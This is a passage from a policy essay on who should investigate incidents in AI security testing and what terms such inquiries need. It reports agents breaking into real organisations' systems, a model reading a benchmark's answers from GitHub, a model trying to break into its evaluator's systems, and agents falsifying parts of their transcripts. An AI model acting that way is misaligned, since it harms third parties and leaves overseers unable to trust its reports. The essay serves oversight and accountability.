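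A shortage of expertise is a more lasting problem. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in the same analysis that a proposed system of compulsory government testing would work only as well as the testing agency's capacity allowed. An investigating body would have an easier job, because it would deal with a few serious incidents a year instead of every new model. It could employ a small permanent staff of security investigators and lawyers, and bring in developers and evaluators as parties. Paying enough to keep AI specialists would still be hard.

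A board modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board could also end partway through an investigation. A statute would protect it better than an executive order, but not completely. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair, before Brown's term ended. Fixed terms and a requirement to publish a report at the end of every investigation would at least make interference visible.

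Developers may also fear that a public body would leak their secrets, and governments may want to hide what a model can do to a computer network. Some of these concerns are reasonable. The NTSB's rule is a workable way to handle trade secrets, because the company can object to disclosure but the investigator decides. National security concerns are harder to handle, because a government could classify evidence that embarrassed it.

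That matters most when the government ran the test. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would sit in the Commerce Department, which also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's evaluator of AI models. Before 1975, the NTSB was similarly inside the department whose decisions it had to examine. Britain has a similar problem, because the department that houses AISI has also sponsored the data protection regulator.

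Annex 13 offers a way round this. A country where a crash happens can hand all or part of the investigation to another country, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives in any case. Under a similar AI treaty, Britain could have asked a third country to lead an inquiry into AISI's test, and the United States could have sent representatives because Anthropic and OpenAI built the models. The Manchester Compact could include such a clause, but few countries yet have investigators able to lead an inquiry like this.

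## Which arrangement suits which incident?

There are five possible arrangements. A contributor can investigate itself and publish its evidence, or a developer can run the inquiry and have an outsider review it. Another evaluator, a standing panel whose charter the companies signed in advance, or a public body with legal powers can also lead the inquiry. Until more countries have such a body, most inquiries will depend on what developers and evaluators agree to.

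| Test | Self-investigation with published evidence | Developer's inquiry with outside review | Another evaluator | Standing panel | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good, unless the government contributed |
| Expertise | Good | Good | Good | Good | Fair |
| Access | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Power to compel evidence | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
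| Freedom to publish | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Speed | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |

These ratings are judgements. Nobody seems to have tried the standing panel design on an AI incident, and the ratings for the public body are based mostly on aviation.

*Self-investigation* can't be independent, however honest the staff are. They know the test better than anyone and can start within minutes. They can read all their own organisation's records but not the other contributors'. The organisation can order its own staff to answer questions, but not a contractor's engineers. It also controls what the report says, so readers can check only the evidence it chooses to publish.

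*Outside review* makes a developer's inquiry more independent, although the developer usually picks the reviewer and sets the scope. The developer's staff supply expertise, and the reviewer can catch their mistakes. The reviewer sees what the developer hands over and can't compel it to share more. Reviewers can publish their conclusions, but in METR's case OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Outside review can be quick. METR, for example, reached OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack and published its report four weeks later.

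*Another evaluator* had no part in the incident and understands how tests fail, but it often needs the same developers' models for its own work. It gets access only from parties that sign an agreement with it, and it has no power over anyone else. Its freedom to publish varies by agreement. Negotiating also takes time. Anthropic was already talking to METR on 30 July, but the two did not announce an agreement until September.

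*A standing panel* can be independent if outsiders appoint it and members with conflicts of interest stand aside. It can have enough members to cover the skills a case needs. Its charter gives it access to every signatory's records, but it can enforce that right only as a contract. It decides on redactions itself and can start at once because nobody has to negotiate terms first.

*A public body* is independent unless its own government contributed to the incident. It would have to hire or borrow AI specialists. The law can give it access, let it compel evidence and protect its right to publish. It can release urgent facts within weeks, but a full inquiry takes longer, and creating the body could take years.

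### Which should come first?

These arrangements work best in sequence. The evaluator contains the incident, and then each contributor should separately write down what it knows. Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular, which probably helped both companies repair the fault. But two companies that write an account together may leave out differences that an investigator would want to see, such as different understandings of what each had promised about internet access.

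The panel then decides how serious the incident is and who should investigate. If a contributor withholds evidence, or the harm is severe, a public body should take over and use what the panel has collected. Another evaluator can work under either the panel or the public body as a technical specialist.

An outsider that has reviewed a developer's inquiry should not lead the next one, because it may have to decide whether its own review was good enough. Outsiders also should not wait for a contributor to finish investigating itself. Aventis's inconclusive inquiry into its site doctor gave the company a reason to send her data to the FDA, although it did not delay anyone.

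### When does an incident need outsiders?

A full inquiry into every mistake would exhaust the few people able to do the work. It would also give evaluators a reason to keep quiet about near misses.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes an incident from this summer. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, was evaluating Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The firm had blocked most of the internet but left GitHub open so that the test machine could maintain its software. Kimi K3 found the benchmark's files on GitHub and read the answers. This made the score invalid but harmed nobody outside the evaluation. Frontier Security could investigate such an incident well on its own, provided it published the correction.

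AISI has described a case that came closer to causing harm. It had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, and the model did no damage. AISI's July incident also combined a faulty task, a persistent model and a route to the internet, so evaluators should record the causes of near misses.

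| Severity | What happened | Example | Who investigates | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Nobody outside the test suffered harm or an attack | Kimi K3 | The evaluator | Short report to the panel within 30 days |
| Limited | Agents probed or contacted outsiders but gained no access and did no damage | Epoch AI's website | The evaluator or developer, with a reviewer chosen by the panel | Public report within 60 days |
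| Serious | Agents broke into a real system, spread malicious code or repeatedly deceived real people | The Irregular incidents; AISI's July test | An outside team appointed by the panel | Basic facts in six weeks, full report in four months |
| Grave | Somebody was hurt, an essential service failed or the damage is still spreading | An agent that shuts down a hospital's network (hypothetical) | A public body with legal powers | Warnings at once, full report when ready |

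The boundaries and deadlines are judgements. The rule that contributors shouldn't classify their own incidents has better evidence behind it, since Google decided that three break-ins did not require an announcement. When the facts are unclear, the panel should start at the higher level and move down later. It should also move an incident up a level if the same cause has appeared within the past year. For near misses, it could recheck a random sample of reports, much as the colleges did with Gujarat's pollution audits.

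### What records would the investigators need?

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the causes of an agent's actions into three groups: how developers built the agent, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how it handled the task. These errors include overlooking information, misunderstanding it, choosing badly and carrying out a choice badly. They don't assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

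Claude Opus 4.7's break-in shows why an investigator needs evidence about the circumstances, the model's error and its training. The circumstances included an open connection and a false statement in the prompt that there was none. According to Anthropic, the model wrongly assumed that the real company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's site and the names matched. Its training may explain why it almost never questioned that assumption. An investigator who had only the network settings would find the open connection, but not the false statement in the prompt, the model's error or the possible role of its training.

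The table applies the main records listed by Ezell and colleagues to the Irregular incidents.

| Record | Question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| Prompts and everything the model read | What signs did the model have that a target was real? |
| The model's reasoning and actions, with times | When did it first write that the target was real, and what did it do next? |
| Logs from the software connecting the model to its tools | Why couldn't Claude Opus 4.6 abandon its task in January? |
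| The state of each tool and account before and after | What did the agent create, change or take? |
| Exact model version and settings, including random seeds | Can somebody else replay the run? |
| Records of changes to the model and its software | Did a recent update introduce the behaviour? |

Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in the incident report and keep the complete ones for investigators. This suits a system that grades incidents by severity, because an evaluator can write a short report on a near miss and still keep the evidence for a longer inquiry.

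Their list focuses on the agent and its tools. To find out who opened Irregular's connection, investigators would also need contracts, approvals, staff messages and the hosting company's network logs.

Network logs also provide a check on transcripts, which agents can falsify. In the Hugging Face attack, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it could still mislead an investigator who relied on transcripts alone. At least one set of logs should therefore come from a system the agent can't write to. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security.

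How long to keep records is harder to settle. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, about six months after a 30-day limit on test records would have erased the evidence. Keeping records of hacking tests for at least a year seems sensible.

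The law only partly protects agent logs. ComplexDiscovery explains that under American court rules, a company may have to preserve them once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The harshest penalties for losing them apply only if the company meant to deprive someone of the evidence. An evaluation contract should therefore require that logs be preserved as soon as anyone suspects an incident, whether or not a lawsuit seems likely.

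### Who should have investigated the Irregular incidents?

Suppose that Irregular and its four clients had already signed a panel's charter when Anthropic found the suspicious runs on Thursday 23 July.

In the first hour, Anthropic stops its tests, as it did in reality, and phones Irregular. Irregular copies the network settings before closing the connection, because closing it could erase the best evidence of how it came to be open. Both companies stop deleting logs and save usable copies of the models. Irregular also asks its hosting company to keep its network records.

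In reality, Anthropic notified Irregular four days later, long enough for Irregular to run a complete evaluation for another client. Under the charter, Irregular would tell every client and the panel within 24 hours. Anthropic would have 72 hours to tell the companies its models had broken into. The panel would classify the incident as serious and choose a team.

Irregular knows the test environment best, but its staff left the connection open. It also depends on the developers for business, and its investors have money at stake. ComplexDiscovery reports that they invested $80 million in September 2025, at a reported valuation of $450 million. Irregular's engineers should explain the system to the investigators but have no say in the findings.

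Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each supplied a model and have an interest in blaming Irregular. None could examine the whole affair without reading its competitors' confidential transcripts. They should provide evidence and technical help.

*AISI* had no reported part in these incidents. But it began its own test with open internet access two days after Anthropic's discovery, so any standard it applied to Irregular would also apply to itself. It also needs access to the same developers' models. It could serve as a witness on common practice.

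METR has the right skills for questions about the models. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and has probed the internal monitoring systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. It isn't short of money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But its ties are mainly to the developers, so it should not judge whether they supervised Irregular properly. METR has also disclosed two security incidents of its own this year, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the panel should still ask how it would protect the victims' data.

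*A security firm* can trace an open connection without studying AI. But it may compete with Irregular, as Frontier Security might, or work for a client, as Accenture already does as an evaluator for Anthropic. A firm that investigates ordinary break-ins and doesn't test AI models would be a better choice.

*The affected organisations* may want compensation. One is a security company whose scanner leaked its credentials, so it would also be judging its own precautions. But the organisations' server logs don't depend on Irregular's or Anthropic's records. They should supply those logs and comment on the draft.

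The team should therefore have a lead investigator from a security firm that has done no recent work for Irregular or its clients, a lawyer experienced in contract disputes, and METR's specialists to examine the models' behaviour. The lead would interview Irregular's engineers, the lawyer would compare the contracts with the companies' messages, and METR would replay the runs. Because METR has worked with all four developers, a university group without such ties should recheck METR's main findings.

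After six weeks, in early September, the team would publish an interim report giving the number of break-ins, the setting that caused them and the clients involved. That would have been about two weeks before Google disclosed its three cases. In the final report, due in late November, the team would set out who had decided what and which test scores were unreliable. METR could do much of the work on model behaviour under its existing agreement with Anthropic, so the two investigations need not compete.

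### Who can investigate a government evaluator?

AISI's incident is harder because many of the obvious candidates to investigate it have ties to AISI. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so the department's officials would be judging an institute they are responsible for. The National Cyber Security Centre supported AISI's repairs, so it would be checking work it had helped with.

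AISI's usual partners have similar problems. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope, but METR receives funding from AISI. The US government's institute tested OpenAI's o1 model with AISI in 2024, which Ezell and colleagues cite as an example of collaborative evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI are contributors themselves.

No existing organisation is an obvious choice, so the government would have to assemble a small inquiry. It could have three members: a chair from outside government with experience of investigations, a computer security investigator, and an AI specialist from abroad with no ties to AISI, Anthropic or OpenAI. A minister from another department should appoint them, after a committee of MPs has approved the names and the terms. The law doesn't require the committee's approval, but without it the government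 would be choosing its own investigators.

A full public inquiry would be excessive, since AISI found no resulting harm. The three members could begin informally. If officials withheld evidence, the minister could convert the inquiry into one with legal powers under the Inquiries Act. Those powers would be hard to use to obtain records held in California, so the report should name any developer that refused to help.

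AISI would contain the incident much as it did, but tell Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub the same day. Before anyone removes material the agent left online, AISI should save a complete copy for the investigators, especially since this agent had edited its own posts.

AISI would still publish its own account after a week, and the inquiry would start within a fortnight. The security investigator and the AI specialist would check the 19 known actions against network logs. They would also read a random sample of the 112 runs in which AISI found nothing wrong. AISI promised in August to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and the inquiry should ask for the results.

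Meanwhile, the chair would interview the staff who approved internet access and the people at Anthropic and OpenAI who agreed to switch off the classifiers. The chair would mainly try to find out whether anyone reconsidered the test after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry would publish the basic facts after six weeks and a full report after four months. The full report would go to the MPs as well as the minister.

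An outsider could check AISI's repairs with a simple test. They would put a decoy server on the internet, try to reach it from a test machine that should have no access, and time how long AISI's monitors took to detect the attempt.

### What are the minimum terms?

The table sets out terms for a serious incident and separates what rests on evidence from what is judgement.

| Term | Minimum | Evidence | Judgement |
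|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any break-in, malicious code outside the test or repeated deception of real people; the panel decides | Google kept three break-ins quiet for seven weeks | Where to draw the line |
| Appointment | A body outside the industry and any government department involved | Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly after a reform that included this | That the result carries over to investigations |
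| Preservation | Original logs, settings, approvals and usable copies of the models, from the first hour until a year after the final report | METR could not replay the Hugging Face attack without the main model | How long to keep them |
| Notice | Other developers concerned and the panel within 24 hours; victims within 72 hours | In Rennes, volunteers received another dose because nobody asked about the sick man in time | The exact deadlines |
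| Recusal | Anyone with ties to a contributor stands aside from findings about it, and takes no work from it for two years | The VIGOR committee's chair signed a contract with Merck, though nothing shows that it changed a decision | The two-year limit |
| Redactions | The investigators decide, mark every cut and say whether a finding depends on it | METR has published notices of this kind; the NTSB has the final say on trade secrets | Applying the NTSB's rule to AI companies |
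| Dissent | Contributors' replies and any investigator's disagreement appear with the report | The French inspectors published replies with their answers | Publishing disagreements within the team |
| Remedies | Somebody who did not design them tests them within six months and publishes the result | AISI and Irregular each judged their own repairs | The method and the deadline |

A near miss needs only the rules on preserving records and giving notice, and the evaluator could delete the records after a year if nothing similar had happened. A limited incident also needs an independent reviewer, marked redactions and a reply from the target. Grave incidents need all the terms, with legal penalties for breaking them.

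METR said that some of Anthropic's redactions to its November assessment were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR and OpenAI worked out the wording of such descriptions together, which gave OpenAI some influence over how serious a gap appeared. The investigators should write the descriptions alone. If they can't describe a redaction safely, a second outsider should read the full text and state publicly whether the conclusion still follows.

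The rule on dissent would also help readers who face rival reports. OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face attack, but METR did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. Investigators can leave some disputes unsettled, such as the one between Anthropic and AISI over why newer models behave better, but they should print the competing explanations together and say what further test could decide between them.

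Developers could agree on these terms without a new law. Country News reported that OpenAI promised in August to convene national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If OpenAI's talks produce no agreement, a single developer could still write the rules on preservation, notice and interviews into its next contract with an evaluator, and accept the same duties itself.
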